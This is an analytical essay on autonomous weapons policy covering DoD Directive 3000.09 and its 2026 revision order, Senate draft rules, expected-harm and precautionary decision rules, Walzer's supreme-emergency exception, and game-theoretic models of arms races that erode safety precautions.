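Human-machine teaming needs a working link and enough time for a person to decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that the planned Golden Dome missile shield would include interceptors in space. The hope is to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. If the sensors took 30 seconds to confirm a launch and the interceptor took 50 seconds to arrive, a person would have 10 seconds to decide.

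People could still decide beforehand when to switch the automatic mode on. Leaving it on in peacetime would risk an attack on a rocket carrying a satellite, but that risk might be acceptable in a war. People would choose when to use the mode, but would not judge each shot. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates more such cases. NDTV quotes it as predicting that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

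### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy requires some of these limits. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before going on. The 2012 version mentioned only time. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so commanders could comply while letting a drone search a whole province.

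The weapon must go through realistic tests against an enemy that adapts. The 2012 version required these tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence". The newer standard is more realistic because a clean test record can prove little, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient. Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly when it behaves unexpectedly.

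Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings, or to the countermeasures it is likely to face, requires a new review.

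Several kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- non-lethal weapons, such as some jammers, that act on equipment without physical force.

Supervised defences are exempt from the directive's senior review only if they target equipment, not people. The exemption would probably still cover systems like the Patriot, the type with the best-known record of killing friendly airmen, because an aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew inside. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing.

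The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, not on everything it can do. This matters for drones like the Altius, which Just Security gives as an example of a weapon capable of more autonomy than its operators used. Commanders need permission to use an exempt weapon in an unapproved way. In an emergency, though, only that rule would keep them from using full autonomy, because the software would already be on board.

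The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A state facing a large threat can nearly always claim such a need, so the review is easiest to waive when the state is most tempted to use an untested weapon. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception but still separately requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

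Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. It doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, and it doesn't cover mines or cyberweapons. It is also hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive, because the department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

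In an October 2026 congressional audit, the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The audit concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI rather than Directive 3000.09, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. But the directive also requires monitoring, and without it operators wouldn't know when to recall a weapon.

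### The order to rewrite it

President Donald Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to revise it and called for a new review every year. The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI and reduce "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which would be difficult with a drone that nobody can contact.

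Michael had told senators two weeks earlier that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of what enemies could now do and what the United States had learned in Iran. The Pentagon asked to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, which supports the claim that the rules were written for a smaller programme.

The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or enemy can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible for a weapon in battle, because an enemy might steal a supplier's ability to switch it off, and the supplier could use that ability as leverage in a dispute. But a company that discovered a dangerous flaw could not stop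 the weapon and would have to persuade the government to act. The memorandum does not prevent the armed forces from keeping their own stop signal.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a week after the order, he questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the dangers to American troops and host countries. He also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and whether the Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He later told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war.

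A defence official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is wrong if "in the loop" means approving each attack. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further human action. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego about the rewrite because he expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should make human judgement a legal requirement.

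The September deadline passed, and no revised directive was public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth signed a memo on September 28 to speed up approval of defences against drones. The memo directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and allows temporary approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. This is reasonable for a base under attack, provided the temporary approvals actually expire. Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare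 Command*).

### The Senate's draft law

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the rules as largely endorsing such weapons while trying to define the human judgement that the directive leaves vague. They would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe, and that the weapon records how it selected its targets. The bill would also write the Pentagon's review process into law, ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a central record of failures and near misses.

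Some of these rules are hard to apply to a weapon that can't be recalled. Nobody can take manual control of a drone once the enemy has jammed its link, so a strict reading would rule out the drones most useful under jamming. A looser reading might accept a drone that shuts itself down after 20 minutes. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

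None of this is law yet. The House passed its defence bill in July, and the Senate's version stalled the same month when a vote to begin debate failed. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will lead the next attempt. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its rules, is in line to chair the committee.

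## How to compare the benefit with the risk

The simplest way for a state to decide whether the weapon's benefit is worth the risk is to multiply the deaths in each outcome by the chance of that outcome, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the lowest total. A state in danger rarely has good numbers, and many philosophers reject the method even when the numbers are good. It is still the best place to start, because it shows which estimates the decision depends on.

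### The break-even rule

A first estimate needs five quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the enemy attacks
- *L*, the number of people an attack would kill if the state did not use the weapon
- *e*, the share of those deaths that the weapon would prevent
- *p*, the chance that the operators lose control of the weapon
- *H*, the number of people the weapon would then kill.

Full use saves *q* × *e* × *L* lives on average and costs *p* × *H*, so it beats restraint when

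*q* × *e* × *L* > *p* × *H*

The two sides are equal when *p* is *qeL/H*, which is the break-even probability.

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of happening and would kill 10,000 people, and the weapon would prevent 60% of those deaths. Using the weapon would then save 3,000 lives on average. If losing control of it would kill 100,000 people, the break-even probability of losing control is 3,000 divided by 100,000, or 3%. The state should not use the weapon if the probability is higher than that.

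This version of the rule assumes that the state switches the weapon on before it knows whether an attack is coming. If the state can wait until the attack has begun, it takes the risk only when there is an attack to stop. Then *q* drops out of the formula, and the break-even probability doubles to 6%.

The sum includes only deaths. A government that also fears occupation has to either add a number for occupation or admit that it has left occupation out.

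### Why the next best option matters

Suppose the state could use the same weapon within limits. Bounded use would prevent 50% of the deaths instead of 60%, with a 1% chance of a loss of control that would kill 2,000 people. On average, it would save 2,500 lives and lose 20, for a net gain of 2,480. Full use would have a net gain of 3,000 minus 100,000 × *p*, so it is better than bounded use only if *p* is below 0.52%.

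Full use of a weapon with a 2% chance of getting out of control is better than restraint but worse than bounded use. It would save 1,000 lives on average, and bounded use would save 1,480 more. Removing the limits accounts for only 500 of the 3,000 deaths that full use would prevent, so the state would be risking 100,000 lives to prevent those 500 deaths.

Supporters of a weapon can make it look better by comparing it with no defence at all. If ordinary air defences would prevent 40% of the deaths, a weapon that raises the share to 60% saves only 1,000 extra lives on average, and the break-even probability against restraint falls from 3% to 1%.

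The comparison can also favour full use. In a mass attack, limits might make the weapon so ineffective that bounded use would prevent only 10% of the deaths. Full use would then be better at any *p* below about 2.5%.

### When nobody knows the chance of failure

For a new weapon, the estimate of *p* comes mostly from tests, and tests without a failure give only an upper limit on *p*. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 0.52% would take about 580 trials without a failure, even if battle were no harder than the trials.

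If *p* is uncertain, the expected-harm rule uses its average. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that *p* is 0.1% but think there is a 10% chance that a hidden flaw raises it to 10%. The average is 1.09%, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. Full use would then save 1,910 lives on average, which is better than restraint but worse than bounded use. The engineers should therefore focus on estimating how likely the flaw is, since it hardly matters whether *p* without the flaw is 0.1% or 0.05%.

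The harm is uncertain too. Losing control might kill 1,000 people in 99 cases out of 100 and, in the remaining case, start a war that killed 10 million. The average is about 101,000 deaths, and the war accounts for 99% of them. If the chance of war were 3% instead of 1%, the average harm would triple and the break-even probability would fall from 3% to 1%. No test can measure that chance, so an official who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing 1% or 3%.

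Michael Walzer, the American political philosopher, argues that leaders have no moral right to be optimistic about risks they impose on other people. He makes this argument in a 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), in reply to the claim that invading Iraq in 2003 would cost less than continuing to contain it. He says this was true only on an optimistic view of the war's costs.

By the same reasoning, a state whose weapon endangers outsiders should use the pessimistic figure for *p*, not the average. If *p* is 10%, full use kills 10,000 people on average to save 3,000. This standard is strict, because the pessimistic figure for an untested weapon will usually be high enough to rule out full use. Bounded use meets the standard much more easily because its limits cap the harm. At the same 10%, it would kill only 200 people on average.

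### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that humanity could not learn from an AI disaster that destroyed it or permanently ruined its future. Some researchers therefore want to give priority to preventing such disasters even if they are unlikely. Few autonomous weapons could cause a disaster of that kind, but some could cause smaller permanent harms. For example, a state that delays releasing a self-spreading cyberweapon can still decide to release it later, but once it has done so it may never get the weapon back.

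This favours waiting, provided the state can learn something in the meantime. Suppose further trials would reveal whether the hidden flaw that the engineers suspect exists. The state would then choose full use if there were no flaw, gaining 2,900 lives, and bounded use if there were one, gaining 2,480. Weighted by the chance of a flaw, the average gain is 2,858 lives. Choosing bounded use without the trials would gain 2,480, so the information is worth up to 378 lives.

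Waiting does little harm if the state uses the weapon within limits during the trials. If the trials take up a tenth of the period in which the enemy might attack, the delay would lose about 38 of those 378 lives. If the state keeps the weapon switched off instead, the trials are worthwhile only if they take less than about 13% of that period.

All this assumes that trials can reveal the flaw. David Parnas argued that some flaws in the missile shield would appear only in a real battle. If the same is true of this weapon, the state learns nothing by waiting. Defeat can also be permanent, since a country that has been destroyed cannot later decide to use the weapon.

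### Three decision rules

Some people would not rely on averages when so much is uncertain. They might instead use a worst-case rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or a precautionary rule, which means rejecting any option with more than a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. Under one version of the precautionary rule, they might reject anything with more than a 0.1% chance of killing over 50,000 people. The table shows how all three rules apply to the same example, with a 1% chance of losing control under full use.

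| | Restraint | Bounded use | Full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of deaths | 5,000 | 2,520 | 3,000 |
| Deaths in the worst case | 10,000 | 7,000 | 104,000 |
| Chance of more than 50,000 deaths | None | None | 1% |

Bounded use is the best option here under all three rules. If the state had no way to limit the weapon, however, full use would be best under the expected-harm rule and restraint would be best under the other two. The rules also give different results if the chance of losing control under full use falls to 0.2%. Full use then has the lowest average, at 2,200 deaths, but bounded use is still best under the other two rules.

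A state can apply the worst-case rule without knowing *p*, but the rule would reject full use even if the chance of losing control were one in a billion. It can also make a state give up a good defence because of a small change. If a failure under bounded use killed 6,000 people instead of 2,000, the worst case would rise to 11,000 deaths, and the rule would switch to restraint. This switch would nearly double the average number of deaths, from 2,560 to 5,000.

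Critics of precaution usually object that doing nothing is risky too, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued about environmental and health rules. Suppose the precautionary rule defined a catastrophe as more than 6,000 deaths. Restraint has a 50% chance of exceeding that, and full use has at least a 1% chance. Bounded use has a 0.5% chance, because an attack and a failure together would kill 7,000 people. The rule would exclude all three options, so it would not help the state choose between them.

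A precautionary rule avoids this only if there is a reason to treat deaths from the state's own weapon differently from deaths the enemy causes. One such reason is that the state is responsible for what its own weapon does, and bystanders have a right not to be killed by it. The size of the harm can't be the reason, because the sum already includes it.

### Bystanders' rights as a limit

Walzer thinks recognising people's rights should stop this kind of arithmetic. He describes killing 278,966 civilians (a made-up number) to save an unknown but probably larger number of people as "fantastic, godlike, frightening, and horrendous".

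If bystanders had an absolute right never to be put in danger, almost no war would be permissible. The traditional solution is the doctrine of double effect. It forbids deliberately killing civilians but allows an attack that will foreseeably kill some as a side effect, if the deaths are not out of proportion to the good the attack does. Walzer adds that attackers must try to reduce those deaths, even at some risk to their own soldiers.

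A state that sends an unpredictable weapon against an invading army can't always justify it under the doctrine by saying that it doesn't intend to kill civilians. Walzer's example is the British bombing of Germany. A British study in 1941 found that only about 22% of the bombers sent there attacked their target and dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer thinks it would have been dishonest to call a factory the target and the destruction of the surrounding city a side effect. A state that knows its weapon often strays is in much the same position, though it is hard to say how often is too often.

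A limit based on rights could cap any one bystander's risk of death. Suppose the cap is 1 in 100,000, and the 100,000 deaths would all occur in a neutral country of 5 million people. With a 1% chance of losing control, full use exposes each person there to a risk of 1 in 5,000. Full use would meet the cap only if *p* were 0.05% or less. Bounded use meets the cap because it exposes each person to a risk of 1 in 250,000.

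Unlike the break-even probability, the cap doesn't change when the weapon would save more lives. This protects bystanders from a government that exaggerates the threat, but it also means the cap would stay the same even if the state were about to be destroyed.

### Supreme emergency

Walzer allows one exception, for what he calls a supreme emergency. The danger must be imminent and of "an unusual and horrifying kind", such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people. Ordinary military defeat is not enough. There must also be no other way to fight and win.

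Walzer's example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940, when bombers were its only means of attacking Germany and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Bombing cities meant committing a crime for certain in the hope of preventing a Nazi victory, which he calls an immeasurable evil. Walzer thinks Britain's leaders had to take that gamble, and that they still wronged the people they killed. He applies the same reasoning to a threat against a single nation, though "not without hesitation and worry".

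Walzer was writing about killing civilians on purpose. Endangering them with an unreliable weapon is normally less serious, so an emergency that excused the bombing should also excuse the weapon. But few threats would qualify as such an emergency. An attack that killed 10,000 people in a country of 50 million would be terrible, but the country would survive it. In the example above, the state could also defend itself with bounded use, so it cannot claim the exception.

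Walzer's discussion of Hiroshima shows how a government can overlook other options. American leaders defended the atomic bomb as an alternative to an invasion that they thought might cause a million more American casualties. But they had planned that invasion because they demanded that Japan surrender unconditionally. Walzer argues that they should have tried to negotiate first. A state that compares its weapon with a bloody offensive of its own should also ask whether it needs the offensive.

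### Objections to the exception

Alex Bellamy argues in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that Britain never faced the choice Walzer describes between bombing cities and risking defeat. British air commanders had favoured attacks on industrial cities since 1918 and had therefore neglected the alternatives. John Slessor, an officer, had proposed using aircraft against an enemy army's supply lines, as the Americans did successfully before D-Day. It is also unclear whether bombing cities worked, since German production was more than three times as high in July 1944 as in February 1942.

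This objection applies well to autonomous weapons. Suppose a state spends ten years and most of its budget on a swarm that it can't recall. When it is invaded, it may truthfully say that it has nothing else, but that is partly its own doing.

Bellamy would ban the deliberate killing of civilians even in a supreme emergency. But in such an emergency he would let a state do almost anything to military targets, including using small nuclear weapons against concentrations of troops, provided the targets were important enough and the civilian deaths unintended. He admits that he can't prove that fewer civilians would die under this rule. It protects civilians better from deliberate killing than from recklessness. Since a failing autonomous weapon kills civilians unintentionally, Bellamy's rule might permit weapons that Walzer's would forbid outside a supreme emergency.

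Other critics object to what the exception implies. Benbaji, in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, notes that accepting the argument means accepting that leaders who use it violate their victims' rights, as terrorists do. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, argues that the exception would also justify terrorism against innocent people. According to Bellamy, Brian Orend thinks that a supreme emergency is a tragedy in which every option is seriously wrong, but that a government would be irresponsible to let its citizens be massacred.

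Walzer also has defenders. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, finds the exception morally troubling but tightly limited. *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* calls Walzer's version vague and unacceptable as it stands, but it also finds the alternatives from Orend and two other critics unattractive, and its own position is similar in structure to Walzer's. Without some exception of this kind, it is hard to avoid saying that a people must accept extermination if its only defence would endanger outsiders.

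### Who declares the emergency

Bellamy's most practical objection is that any political leader can make a plausible case for an emergency. Serbian leaders in the 1990s could have claimed that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would mean the massacre of Serbs. Walzer saw this danger too, and advised "a wary disbelief of wartime rhetoric". He criticised Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, for writing in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer pointed out that soldiers and politicians say their backs are to the wall whenever they expect to lose, even when they stand to lose a province and not a whole people.

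*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the question of whether a country's enemies could also use the exception. If they can, a government that invokes it should expect its enemies to make the same argument.

Exaggerating the chance of attack can change the result, even if no one mentions an emergency. If the true chance is 10%, the break-even probability in the first example is 0.6%. A leader who raises the estimate to 50% raises the break-even probability to 3%, and a weapon with a 2% chance of getting out of control becomes acceptable. Intelligence about an enemy's plans is usually secret, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

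Emergency measures also tend to outlast the emergency. Churchill acknowledged in July 1942 that the Soviet and American war efforts had created other ways to win, but Britain's raids on German cities continued until 1945. Walzer concludes that most of their civilian victims died after the emergency had passed. A government could guard against this by deciding in peacetime what would count as an emergency, and by making any permission to use the weapon expire within days unless someone outside the chain of command renewed it.

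### A risk matrix for autonomous weapons

Regulators and safety engineers often use a risk matrix, a table that grades a danger by its likelihood and severity. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues suggest one as a basis for deciding which autonomous weapons to ban, restrict or allow. The Red Cross has called for a ban on unpredictable weapons. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, and that an unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it can do hardly any harm.

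Their method comes from the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC. They divide a weapon's risk into four parts:

- *hazard*, such as its warhead, range and freedom of action
- *exposure*, meaning the people and things within its reach
- *vulnerability*, meaning how badly they would suffer, for example because they can't flee
- *response*, which includes safeguards such as a remote switch-off or a time limit.

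All four affect how severe the harm would be (*H*), while the likelihood (*p*) depends mainly on hazard and response.

The sample matrix has five levels of severity and five likelihood bands that are each 20 percentage points wide. It rates even "major" harm as a low risk if its likelihood falls in the bottom band. Full use in the earlier example would count as low-risk whether *p* was 0.1% or 19%, although at 19% it would kill 19,000 people on average to save 3,000. Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix only as a starting point and mention continuous scales as an alternative. A version for real weapons would need much finer bands at the bottom, because 0.52% and 3% can require different decisions.

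Their treatment of ignorance is more useful. If the evidence behind an estimate is weak, they would rate the danger one band higher, so major harm from a barely tested weapon would move from "low" to "high". This enforces Walzer's ban on optimism crudely, but officials could apply it in an afternoon.

Communities differ in how much risk they will accept, so the process continues after the grade. Blanchard and colleagues suggest measuring a community's tolerance for risk with a formula from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. It divides the damage to one principle, such as sparing civilians, by the importance of a competing interest, such as national security, after giving each a weight. A high result favours sparing civilians. Blanchard and colleagues don't assign any numbers, partly because people could see them as arbitrary.

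If the damage to civilians scores 4 and security scores 2, with equal weights, the result is 2. If a government says its survival is at stake and scores security at 16, the result is 0.25. The result therefore depends on who scores the threat, which is also the weakness of supreme emergency. Blanchard and colleagues want an international forum of armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to settle such questions, but they recognise that a global community able to do so is hard to define. The forum would also have to finish before the crisis, because a state under attack won't wait.

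The comparison also includes what has been called opportunity risk, the chance that overly strict rules will prevent benefits such as better compliance with the laws of war.

### How the Pentagon counts delay

The US Department of Defense now requires officials to treat a delay in approving counter-drone defences as an operational risk. Pete Hegseth set this rule in a September memo, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, according to ExecutiveGov. If nobody answers a request within 30 days, whoever made it must notify the secretary's office.

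In a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance, dated November 5, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrections concerned which lawyers handle the reviews.

The principle is sound, because a base waiting for permission to use a defence goes without its protection, and an official who ignores that loss will be too cautious. Safety and legal reviews also continue under the memo, although the legal ones should normally take no more than 10 days. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memo doesn't change the rules for operating these defences or permit compromises on public safety.

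But the procedure favors approval. An official who refuses must justify the decision in writing, and the announcement mentions no similar duty for one who approves. Some approvals will be mistakes, and they could affect people outside a base. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that the department's guidance lets commanders take defensive action beyond the fence line. Quick approval is often reasonable because many counter-drone systems are not autonomous weapons and could do only limited harm, but approving a large armed swarm that quickly would be much harder to justify.

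The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January applies to far more than drone defences. In it, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*), where "imperfect alignment" means that AI doesn't quite do what people want. Whether this is true of a weapon depends on *p*, *H* and the next best option, and Hegseth drew his conclusion before anyone had estimated them. It may be true of software that schedules repairs. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by how reliably the technology works.

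Hegseth has also included "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department treats as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Tests cause delay, and some are redundant, but a state uses them to find out whether *p* is 0.1% or 10%. In the earlier example, that knowledge was worth up to 378 lives, so an official who records the harm from waiting for a test should also record what the test might reveal.

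## What rivals do to the decision

The break-even rule treats the chance of an enemy attack as fixed. But a rival may have its own autonomous weapon, and its decision to use it can depend on what it expects the state to do. Two governments can each weigh benefit against risk correctly and still end up worse off than if neither had deployed a weapon.

### The deployment dilemma

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to deploy such a weapon. A side that deploys it gains 30 points of military advantage, and the other side loses 30. Each side also loses an average of 10 points for every weapon deployed, because the weapon may get out of control and both have soldiers and civilians within its reach. If both deploy, the advantages cancel out and each side loses an average of 20 points.

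| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −40, B +20 |
| **A deploys** | A +20, B −40 | A −20, B −20 |

If B holds back, A gains 20 by deploying. If B deploys, A loses 20 by deploying too and 40 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by deploying, and the same is true of B. So both deploy and lose 20 each, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

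The dilemma arises because the advantage (30) is larger than the harm a side expects to suffer from its own weapon (10). Neither side counts the 10 points of harm that its weapon does to the other. If each weapon instead did 40 points of harm to each side, a side would be 10 points worse off deploying than holding back, whether or not the other deployed. Both would then hold back without a treaty.

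The problem changes if a side gains only 5 points by deploying alone but still loses 40 in total by facing the weapon without one. A then does best by copying B, so both can safely hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same. Reassurance helps much more here than in the dilemma, where A would deploy even if it were certain that B would not.

The weapons might also be far more dangerous together, because they could start a flash war. If each side lost 100 points when both deployed, A would want to deploy only if B did not. Each side would then have a reason to deploy first and hope the other backed down, but if neither did, the result would be a disaster.

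Bounded use can make the dilemma much less harmful. Suppose limits reduce the weapon's advantage from 30 points to 25 and its expected harm to each side from 10 to 1. A side that removed the limits would gain 5 points of advantage but suffer 9 more points of expected harm, so each side prefers to keep them even if the other doesn't. Both still deploy, but each loses 2 points from the two weapons combined instead of 20. If the limits reduced the advantage by 15 points, however, both sides would remove them. A state that wants its rival to accept limits therefore has a practical reason to look for limits that only slightly reduce the weapon's advantage in battle.

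Rivals who expect to face each other again have another reason for restraint. In the first example, a side that breaks mutual restraint gains 20 points once, then loses 20 in every later round because the other side deploys too. Breaking restraint is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below 50%. Restraint may therefore hold between long-term rivals in peacetime, but this reason doesn't apply to a government that expects to be gone in a month.

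### How a race reduces safety

In the table, the weapon's risk is fixed, but governments also choose how much to spend on testing and safeguards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this choice. The model is about teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but governments face a similar choice with weapons.

Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the chance that its AI is safe. If the AI is not safe, every team suffers the same disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival winning with a safe AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

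Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader takes precautions of 0.5, the follower can win by taking slightly less than 0.2. That gives the follower nearly a 20% chance of a safe victory, which it prefers to losing. The leader therefore cuts its precautions to 0.3, so that the follower could win only by accepting certain disaster. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. The general rule for two teams is

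*leader's precautions = lead ÷ enmity*, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity of 0.5, the same leader would take precautions of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%. A bigger lead also increases precautions and lowers the chance of disaster. The danger is greatest when two bitter rivals have almost equal skill.

Knowing a rival's skill can increase the danger. Suppose skill varies evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each team then takes half of full precautions, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the teams learn each other's skill, the chance rises to 67% on average, because many pairs turn out to be close in skill. Adding competitors also raises the chance of disaster, to 80% with five teams that don't know anyone's skill. But if skill varies twice as much, so that it matters more than taking risks, two teams without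 this knowledge take full precautions.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply similar reasoning to states adopting a dangerous new military technology. In their model, a small lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race "decisive" when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety.

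They also find that information about rivals' capabilities can either raise or lower the risk. States compete less when they discover a large gap in capabilities, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, they find that a race in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities is safer than one in which each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. This exception helps reconcile the two papers, because the earlier model assumes the most decisive kind of race, in which even the smallest lead wins outright.

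Both models depend on the assumption that greater safety means lower performance. For weapons this is only partly true. A drone that attacks its owner's trucks is both unsafe and ineffective, so early testing improves safety and performance together. The trade-off appears later, when engineers are looking for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 missions and each extra month of tests mainly delays the weapon.

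The models also assume that a disaster would hurt every competitor. If the victims would mostly be bystanders, both sides have even less reason to be careful. But few autonomous weapons are decisive. Russia and Ukraine have copied and countered each other's drones for years without either winning the war, and the temporary lead a new drone gives is a weak reason to skip tests. A government that believes, even wrongly, that its new weapon will settle the war at once, however, will be tempted to take much larger risks.

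### Why a losing side gambles

Suppose leaders value victory at 100 points, defeat at 0 and a disaster caused by their own weapon at −20. The weapon has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If it works, it raises a losing side's chance of victory from 5% to 40%, and a winning side's from 90% to 95%.

| | Without the weapon | With the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Losing side | 5 | 22 |
| Winning side | 90 | 60.5 |

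Although both sides have the same weapon and the same values, only the losing side uses the weapon. It has little left to lose, while the winning side would be risking a victory it already expects.

The small penalty for disaster also matters. Leaders who expect to die or go to prison after a defeat may think a disaster is hardly worse for them. Most of their citizens would survive an ordinary defeat, so they may disagree. If disaster counts as −100, the losing side's score with the weapon falls to −2, and it should hold back. When leaders take a risk that is good for them and bad for their country, political scientists call it "gambling for resurrection".

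Germany took a gamble of this kind in the First World War. In 1916, after American protests, it agreed that its submarines would not sink merchant ships without warning. By December German leaders expected to lose a long war, and Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff calculated that unlimited attacks would force Britain to make peace within five months. The attacks resumed in February 1917, and in April they sank more shipping than he had called for. But the United States entered the war that month, and Britain kept fighting. German commanders kept control of the submarines, but Germany gave up limits on a weapon because it feared it would otherwise be defeated.

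*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a contest between a country that leads in technology and one that lags behind. In the model, a fairly capable laggard facing a bitter enemy may use a risky technology while still behind. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the technology unless it catches up.

A state that is winning should worry about what its enemy will do with an unreliable weapon. It can reduce the danger by offering terms that the enemy's leaders could survive. Demanding unconditional surrender increases the danger, because it makes ordinary defeat look more like a disaster. Offering survivable terms has real drawbacks, since it may let guilty leaders go free and could encourage others to acquire similar weapons.

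### Pressure in smaller wars

Most research on AI and war is about the great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kristina Kempkey, Seán Boddy and Catherine Ge-Wang look at civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states. They count 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They argue that there are three ways these wars could increase the harm from losing control of advanced AI.

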